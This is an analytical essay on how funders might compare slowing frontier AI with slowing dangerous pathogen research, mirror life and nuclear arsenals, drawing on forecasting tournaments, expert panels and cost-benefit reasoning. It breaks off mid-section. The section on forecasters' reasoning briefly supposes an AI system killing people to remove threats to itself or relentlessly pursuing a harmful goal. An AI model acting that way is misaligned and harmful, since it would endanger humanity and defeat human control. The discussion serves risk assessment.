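# How to compare the case for slowing AI with the case for slowing other dangerous technologies

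## What is being compared when slowing AI is set against slowing another technology?

Several technologies could kill a large part of humanity, and governments, foundations and campaigners have too little money and political attention to slow all of them at once. To decide which to prioritize, they have to compare the case for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) with the case for slowing the others. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on one effort. It could press for slower development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), work for tighter limits on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, or try to make nuclear war less likely.

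The comparison is between efforts to slow each technology, each with its own chance of working and its own cost. Spending the $100 million on whichever of the three is most likely to kill billions of people would be right if the money removed the same amount of danger wherever it went, but there is no reason to expect this. Spending may barely reduce a very large risk, because the companies and states behind it have far more money than the foundation and don't want to stop, while a smaller risk may depend on a rule that a few officials can change.

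### The value of slowing

A simple expression holds the parts together. The value of an effort is the chance that it causes a slowdown, times the reduction in the probability of disaster if it does, times the harm of the disaster, minus the benefits that people lose through the delay, all divided by what the effort costs. In symbols:

V = (p × r × H − L) ÷ C

- p is the chance that the effort brings about a slowdown that would not have happened anyway. If a slowdown is coming regardless, p is small however popular the cause.
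- r is the fall in the probability of disaster, in percentage points, given that the slowdown happens. The size of the original risk matters here as a ceiling, since no slowdown can remove more risk than there is.
- H is the harm of the disaster, in lives, money or whatever else the funder counts.
- L is the expected loss from delay, such as medicines that arrive later. These losses occur only if the slowdown does, so L already includes the factor p.
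- C is the cost of the effort.

The case for slowing a technology can be stronger even when its risk is smaller. In an invented example, technology A has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and technology B has a 1% chance. Either disaster would kill a billion people, and a campaign against either technology would cost $100 million.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster without a slowdown | 10% | 1% |
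| Probability of disaster with a slowdown | 9% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the campaign causes a slowdown (p) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected lives saved (p × r × H) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Lives lost to delay if the slowdown happens | 4 million | 500,000 |
| Expected lives lost to delay (L) | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Net lives saved per $1 million (V) | 60 | 900 |

Technology A is ten times as dangerous as technology B, and slowing A would remove twice as much risk as slowing B. The campaign to slow B is still fifteen times better value, mostly because it is twenty times as likely to succeed. But this ranking is fragile, because the two campaigns would tie if A's chance of success were 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

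A change in the losses from delay works differently, because it can make slowing a technology harmful. Slowing A saves 10 million lives in expectation (one percentage point of a billion). If the delay led to more than 10 million deaths, slowing A would do net harm, and a more effective campaign would do more of it. The reduction in risk, r, can also be negative. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists among the common objections that a campaign would mostly hold back the most careful developers and let reckless ones arrive first. Anyone who accepts this objection has to treat r as negative. Grace thinks such objections deserve to be argued through, and leans towards trying to slow AI.

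Governments already use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points in that decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this comes to 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation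 uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

The 0.1 points is a judgement, while almost everything else in that sum is arithmetic. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking the reader to imagine all the worlds that fit present evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which may be right. By their itemised costs, about $300 billion of some $320 billion goes to biological defence, and at most $10 billion each goes to reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI. But they don't divide the 0.1 points among the three, so although the sum can justify the whole package, a foundation with $100 million can't use it to decide which part to fund first.

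The package also does little to slow any technology. Shulman and Thornley can leave out L because vaccines and wastewater monitors take nothing useful away from people. When they discuss slowing, they imagine governments paying researchers large salaries to do other work, and they count this among measures that would place extreme burdens on people alive today. They add that very cautious regulation could deprive people of consumer goods and cures for diseases. Any proposal to slow a technology therefore has to include L.

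### What counts as a disaster

The harm H depends on which disaster the funder has in mind, and writers on the subject use three terms for such disasters. The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of living people die within five years, which today means a little over 800 million deaths. Shulman and Thornley use a threshold about six times higher, 5 billion deaths. A war that killed two billion people would count as a global catastrophe only under the first definition, so figures based on the two definitions cannot be compared without adjustment.

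Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. A disaster from which humanity recovers, even after thousands of years, is not existential. An existential catastrophe also need not involve mass death. If AI systems permanently took control and left most people alive but powerless, many researchers would call that existential, although it might never meet the 10% threshold.

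The ranking can depend on whether a comparison counts all catastrophes or only existential ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley borrow, thinks a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. A funder who counts deaths among people now alive will therefore see much more to gain from reducing the risk of nuclear war than one who counts only permanent losses.

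### What counts as slowing

Slowing means any deliberate reduction in the pace of a technology's development or deployment. Grace counts a general loss of speed, such as from declining funding, and a shift of people and money from riskier work to safer work. The term also covers halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which might mean halting it forever for some systems.

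Governments can slow a technology by refusing to fund the work, declaring a moratorium (a halt for a fixed time or until some condition is met), requiring a licence for each project, or agreeing with other states on a treaty ban. American rules on pathogen research now combine the first three. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal money to the most dangerous experiments. It sends borderline proposals to an independent board, whose review works much like licensing for anyone who wants a grant. It also keeps an earlier suspension of borderline work in force until that board and the agencies' detailed guidance exist.

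The instruments differ in reach. An agency can cut off funding by itself, which makes success more likely, but the cut affects only people who depend on its money. A treaty could affect nearly everyone, but rivals would have to agree to it. Two campaigns to slow the same technology can therefore have quite different values of p and r, so anyone comparing technologies has to specify the instrument.

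Nuclear weapons fit the scheme awkwardly because they already exist. For them, the counterpart of slowing is limiting their spread to new states, their numbers, and how quickly leaders can fire them. Taking missiles off high alert lowers the probability of a war by mistake. Cutting arsenals may lower the harm of a war more than its probability, so for nuclear measures r × H is best read as the total fall in expected harm.

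### The candidates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability began to climb faster around 2024, when developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers reached no consensus. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that followed from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms.

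Legislators have proposed a much stronger measure, a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Support from the companies should make a campaign more likely to succeed, but no one knows by how much. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties.

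Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The U.S. government calls such work dangerous when it could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
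- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director presented the July 2026 policy as the first explicit prohibition on such work. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. Stopping privately funded experiments would take further legislation, and the policy still permits purely computational design of new agents unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list.

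Microbiologists object to losing the benefits of the banned research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. If that is right, some of the lost benefit is protection against pandemics, which is also the purpose of the ban. An analyst can subtract this lost protection from r or add it to L, but doing both would count it twice.

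Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Existing immune systems might fail to recognise them. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says that scientists might be able to make them in ten to thirty years, and that the result could be catastrophic for human health and ecosystems. The American funding ban already covers the creation of mirror organisms. Banning only the organisms seems to sacrifice little, because nobody has them or depends on them. But mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, as *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains, so how much a ban would sacrifice depends heavily on what lawmakers include in it.

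Nuclear arsenals are growing again. The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and more than half of those were on high alert. The stock available for use was roughly 130 warheads larger than the institute's estimate for a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to agree on a document for the third review conference in a row.

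The benefit at stake in limiting nuclear weapons is deterrence. Governments that believe the weapons protect them from attack will count every cut as a loss, whatever an outside funder thinks. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister said he saw no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

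### Five ways of filling in the terms

Researchers have to estimate p, r and L for each of these candidates, and they have taken five approaches. Some ask specialists and practised forecasters for the probability of each disaster, which gives the ceiling on r. Others doubt that these probabilities mean much, so they compare the dangers qualitatively, by features such as severity and the quality of the evidence. Work on marginal returns estimates how much danger one more dollar or researcher would remove, given what others already spend. Studies of technology ordering examine whether progress in one field raises or lowers the danger from another, and so which should come first. Models of optimal timing compare the risk that a delay removes with the deaths and lost benefits that accumulate during it.

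## How likely do experts and forecasters think each catastrophe is?

The main attempt to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war and pathogens side by side is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for it. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

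### The 2022 tournament

Earlier estimates were hard to compare because writers meant different things by disaster. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls finding definitions of AI risk that ranged from people being annoyed by AI to extinction, and spending about six months on precise wording. The tournament used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The nuclear questions covered weapons used by terrorists as well as states, but not accidents at power plants.

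The forecasters worked in four stages from June to October 2022. Each person first gave probabilities independently. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their numbers. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. People gave written reasons at every stage. They typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

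The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and few early events are good proxies for the long-run outcome. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

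Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and those who do this well may or may not be good at predicting the future. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave 0.24%, against 3% for the whole group, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social circle who have discussed forecasts a lot. The institute has since scored the 38 questions whose answers are known (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*), but none of them is about a catastrophe in 2100.

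The organisers worried that a written debate about how to kill billions of people with a disease would itself be dangerous. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes how they instead put the pathogen questions in short surveys before and after the tournament, without explanations or team discussion. The pathogen figures in the table come from the later survey and have had less scrutiny than the rest.

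| Median probability by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: superforecasters | Over 10% of people die: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecaster figures come from roughly the same people in every row, so they can be read as a ranking. The expert figures can't be read that way, because about 30 AI specialists supplied those for AI, 13 nuclear specialists those for nuclear weapons and seven biorisk specialists those for pathogens, while the bottom row covers experts from every field. People who choose to study a danger may well be those who fear it most, so comparing their answers partly compares how worried each profession is. Experts from other fields also answered the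 nuclear questions, which provides a check on this. They gave the same 8% for a catastrophe as the nuclear specialists but only 0.19% for extinction, about a third of the specialists' figure.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

Superforecasters thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as one from AI. For extinction they reversed the order and put AI about five times higher. Dividing one set of medians by the other gives a rough idea of why. On their numbers, about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, against about 18% of AI catastrophes. (These are ratios of medians, so no single forecaster need have believed them.)

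In their written explanations, many forecasters said that killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take either a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from the fires blocks sunlight and harvests fail. They disagreed sharply about nuclear winter. Some believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. But even a terrible war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and forecasters expected people on isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra to survive it.

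Estimates of AI extinction risk were also lower because several teams expected remote groups to survive, arguing that an AI system would have no reason to hunt down people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that it might kill people deliberately, to remove a threat to itself, or might damage something everyone needs. One team gave the example of a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Unlike a nuclear war, which ends when the combatants stop firing or run out of warheads, an AI system that kept pursuing a harmful goal would have no such stopping point. Anyone who finds such a system plausible at all therefore has reason to give it a large share of the extinction risk.

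Experts and superforecasters also disagree about whether engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons are more likely to cause extinction. Biorisk experts put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons, although the experts' figure for a catastrophe is much higher for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters give nuclear weapons the higher probability on both measures, and about seven times higher for extinction. The two groups' estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of about four for catastrophe and a hundred for extinction.

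This second reversal is weak evidence for preferring one cause to the other. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the later one, so a single changed answer could move the median. Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the biorisk experts' 1% estimate.

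The reversal between AI and nuclear weapons comes from the forecasts of 88 people. It matters even to a funder who cares only about people now alive. The 10% column alone favors nuclear weapons, but an extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest event in that column. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 10% of 8.3 billion people, the least that could qualify, the superforecasters' medians imply that nuclear weapons kill 33 million people in expectation through such catastrophes and 6 million through extinction, a total of 39 million. For AI, the figures are 15 million and 32 million, or about 46 million in total before rounding. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 20% of people on average, nuclear weapons have the higher expected toll, at 71 million to AI's 61 million. The two tie if the average is about 14%, but nobody in the tournament forecast that average.

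The probabilities are much higher when the death threshold is lower. In the main part of the tournament, the institute asked about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of people (about 80 million today) within five years. Superforecasters put the probability of this by 2100 at 4%, five times their figure for the 10% threshold. Biorisk experts put it at 10.25%.

Some surveys count much smaller events as "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In the severity scale from MIT FutureTech, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, and economic losses of $100 billion can also qualify, even with no deaths. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of the toll that the tournament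 required. Comparing these AI figures with the tournament's 4% for nuclear weapons would make AI look far more dangerous simply because the threshold for a catastrophe was lower.

The choice of date can also change the order. Both groups thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Superforecasters put the chances at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, and the specialists put them at 1% and 0.35%. By 2050, the specialists had AI ahead, at 5% to 3.4%, while superforecasters still had nuclear weapons ahead, at 1.83% to 0.73%. It makes sense that nuclear weapons lead at the earlier date, since the warheads already existed in 2022 and AI systems able to kill a tenth of humanity did not. The later dates are more relevant to a campaign that would take twenty years to work.

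When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The foundation with $100 million likewise needs to know where additional money would help most.

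### Toby Ord's earlier ranking

Before the tournament, people often cited a table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years:

- 10% from AI that does not share human aims
- 3.3% from engineered pandemics
- 0.1% from nuclear war
- 0.01% from all natural causes together

Ord's total, including risks not listed here, was one in six. Existential catastrophes include outcomes other than extinction, so his figures should be somewhat higher than the tournament's even if everyone agreed about the facts.

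Ord ranks the risks in the same order as the experts' extinction figures, with AI first, engineered pathogens second and nuclear war third, but the gaps between his estimates are much wider. Ord and the superforecasters both put nuclear war at roughly ten times the natural risks or a little more. They differ on AI, which Ord puts at a hundred times the nuclear risk and the superforecasters at about five times. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks is therefore right only for nuclear and natural risks. A funder who multiplied each risk by the same chance of success would give AI overwhelming priority over nuclear war using Ord's numbers, but only a modest lead using the superforecasters'.

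Karger points out in the interview that Ord's numbers are one person's judgement, and that Ord may not have deep knowledge of every field in the table. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* asks how Ord arrived at one in ten thousand for natural pandemics, when the probability could be many orders of magnitude smaller. People find it hard to tell tiny probabilities apart, which affects the superforecasters' 0.01% as much as Ord's estimate.

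### Current forecasts for AI

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About every six weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute now questions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. That round used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament.

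This time the institute asked for separate probabilities under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP*, from the panel's first year, gives more concrete examples of rapid progress, such as AI that writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

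| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under the rapid scenario, the estimated risk is about twelve times as high up to 2030 and five times as high for the later dates. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants also raised their estimates sharply when asked to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrives by 2070. Superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

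Even in the rapid scenario, the 10% for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 with no scenario attached. But these are different groups, and the institute had recruited some of the 2022 experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

AI's share of the total risk is the most useful figure for comparing it with other technologies. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. So the median expert thinks that, if progress is rapid, AI is about twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons, pathogens and everything else combined, and therefore the largest single risk. With a 30% share, AI could still be the largest single risk, but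 nuclear weapons could also be well ahead of it.

The risk from causes other than AI seems to change little between the scenarios. Under rapid progress, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, if the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is near 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. This calculation is only approximate because it treats medians as if they came from one person.

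It's also unclear which disasters should count as AI catastrophes. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen, one expert might attribute the pandemic to AI and another to biology. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. The Forecasting Research Institute studied the biological side of this overlap separately in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Anyone who adds the panel's AI figure to a separate estimate for engineered pathogens may count the same deaths twice.

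The institute's summary of the wave gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters still consider a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

In 2025 the panel's experts gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 23% on average and the slow scenario about 28%, with the rest on a moderate scenario in between. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. A funder who finds those warnings more credible than the panel did should give more weight to the figures for the rapid scenario.

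### Why the gap is not the effect of slowing AI

By 2100 the two scenarios differ by 8 percentage points. The experts were told to assume that progress had been slow, which could happen in many ways, so they were not forecasting the effect of a slowdown. The difference is therefore not an estimate of r, the fall in the probability of disaster if a slowdown happens. Using it as r would make the value of slowing AI huge, because 800 million or more lives are at stake.

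Progress might be slow because current methods stop improving, because a financial crash ends investment, or because governments agree on a limit. An expert who gives 2% for the slow scenario is averaging over all of these. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert thinks progress is slow in nine out of ten such cases because the technology turns out to be hard, and that the risk in those cases is 1.5%. In the tenth, a treaty holds back a technology that would otherwise advance quickly, and the risk is 6.5% because the treaty may break down or someone may cheat. The average is 2%, the same as the panel's figure, but the treaty lowers the risk only from 10% to 6.5%, so r is 3.5 points, not 8.

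The gap could also understate what a policy would achieve. A treaty might bring inspections and more safety research, which people would have less reason to do if progress were slow for technical reasons, so the risk under a treaty could be below 2%. Part of the gap does reflect an effect of speed itself, since optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is dangerous partly because it leaves society less time to adapt, and a deliberate slowdown would provide some of that time. But the scenarios differ by far more than most policies would change. In 2030, one world has assistants and the other has machines as good as the best people, while a licensing rule or a six-month pause might delay the same systems only slightly.

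The tournament's figures have a related problem. The organisers asked for all-things-considered probabilities, so, as Williams notes, each forecaster had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A low estimate for AI may therefore come from someone who thinks the technology is safe, or from someone who expects governments to restrain it. The forecasts now certainly include some chance of restraint. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A funder who treats these figures as the risk without a slowdown will understate what slowing AI could achieve. Williams suggests asking forecasters for the risk under particular policies instead, which would come much closer to measuring r.

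## How far can these estimates be trusted to rank the risks?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also asked about the next few years. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of those answers with the predictions. The questions concerned biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

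### The short-range results

Superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The participants did have some skill, since educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But superforecasters and experts rank AI and nuclear weapons in opposite orders by risk of catastrophe, and neither group's record gives a funder a reason to prefer its ranking.

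The groups did differ on AI itself. The institute looked at four outcomes that had occurred, three of which were scores on standard tests of language models.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
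| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise about how fast AI systems would improve, so together they should count for little more than one observation, or about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

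Even that is evidence only about the speed of progress, and a superforecaster could accept faster progress and still doubt that AI will kill anyone. This evidence still matters to the ranking because the superforecasters put the two risks close together, at 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for an AI one. If the news since 2022 doubled their AI figure, AI would rank first.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Because the errors run in different directions in different fields, assuming that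 people always underestimate new technology, or always overestimate it, would not correct them. Errors of this kind are also the most likely to change how the risks rank.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. *Long range subjective probability* reports a similar result from Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who had trouble doing better than extrapolation when predicting changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. The institute says its forecasters fell short because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule does well on such questions, but it can't rank catastrophes because it gives each one a probability of zero.

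The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than individual answers by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. The tournament's risk figures are also medians, which is a modest reason to prefer them to any single person's table.

The institute then checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions correlated with their views about the long run. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a funder can't pick out the best short-range forecasters and adopt their ranking of the risks.

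People who were right about actual events were no less worried than the rest, which weakens an argument for the lowest estimates. The argument is that people who understand both sides of the debate may end up less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The test against actual events had only 38 questions, and the groups differed little in skill, so it could have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and worry. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

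### Why more time will not settle it

Karger and colleagues observed that debates about the long run tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. Waiting for the outcome would not help much either, because the probabilities are so small. Superforecasters gave a 97.87% chance of no AI catastrophe by 2100, and AI experts gave 88%. If none occurred, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to about 53%. The absence of extinction would raise it even less, to just under 51%, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

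The worry that draws people to study a danger probably doesn't raise experts' estimates equally in every field, so it could change the ranking of the risks. AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. For catastrophes in their own fields, biorisk specialists gave nearly four times the superforecasters' figure and nuclear specialists gave twice. AI may attract unusually worried people, or AI specialists may know more that generalists have missed. Either way, a funder can't correct the expert figures by dividing them all by the same number.

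### When a shared error cancels out

Some errors affect estimates of every risk alike. One person may be gloomy about everything, and another may default to 1% for anything that sounds unlikely. Habits like these may well explain part of the seventeenfold gap between two groups of superforecasters on extinction from all causes.

If someone's figures are all five times too high, a ranking based on them is still correct. Dividing the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI by five gives 0.8% and 0.43%, which keeps nuclear weapons first by the same ratio. This is a good reason to compare risks within one person's answers before averaging across people. The institute did this with its later panel by calculating AI's share of each expert's total risk, which stays the same if the expert exaggerates every risk by the same factor.

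An error that adds a fixed amount to each estimate is more troublesome. If two risks are really 1% and 0.1%, and a forecaster adds one percentage point to both, the estimates are 2% and 1.1%. The order is right, but a tenfold difference now looks less than twofold. A funder who multiplies these estimates by each campaign's chance of success may then wrongly fund the campaign against the smaller risk.

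Even a purely proportional error matters once the losses from delay are counted, because those losses don't shrink when the risk does. Suppose the campaigns to slow A and B, the invented technologies from the first section, each have a 2% chance of doing so.

| Net lives saved per $1 million | Slowing A | Slowing B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates correct | 1,200 | 900 |
| All risk estimates twice too high | 200 | 400 |

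If both risks are halved, A is still ten times as dangerous as B, but the case for slowing A is no longer stronger, because delaying A leads to eight times as many deaths as delaying B. Shared errors therefore matter fairly little in judging which technology is more dangerous, but they can seriously distort the choice of which one to slow, especially if one technology brings large benefits.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

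In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned it from a research centre that RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) give likelihoods where they think the evidence allows it, but they choose not to base their comparison of the risks on those likelihoods.

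One of their reasons is that there is so little evidence. AI has no history of catastrophes, supervolcanoes have only a very old one, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They argue that structured surveys of experts would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood dangers, and they would have little confidence in a probability from any source. This is a direct objection to using tournaments to rank these risks.

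They also argue that the six dangers are so different that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it showed. For a supervolcano, they give a yearly chance of about 6.7 in 100,000, or roughly 0.2% over thirty years, based on geology. For a nuclear war this century, they report estimates from negligible to more than 80%, because so much depends on what a few leaders decide. Listing 0.2% for a supervolcano beside 40% for a nuclear war would treat a measurement and a guess as the same kind of estimate.

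In 2024, Willis objected to probabilities with almost no record to support them, not to numbers in general. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compared ten hazards by their yearly risk to the United States.

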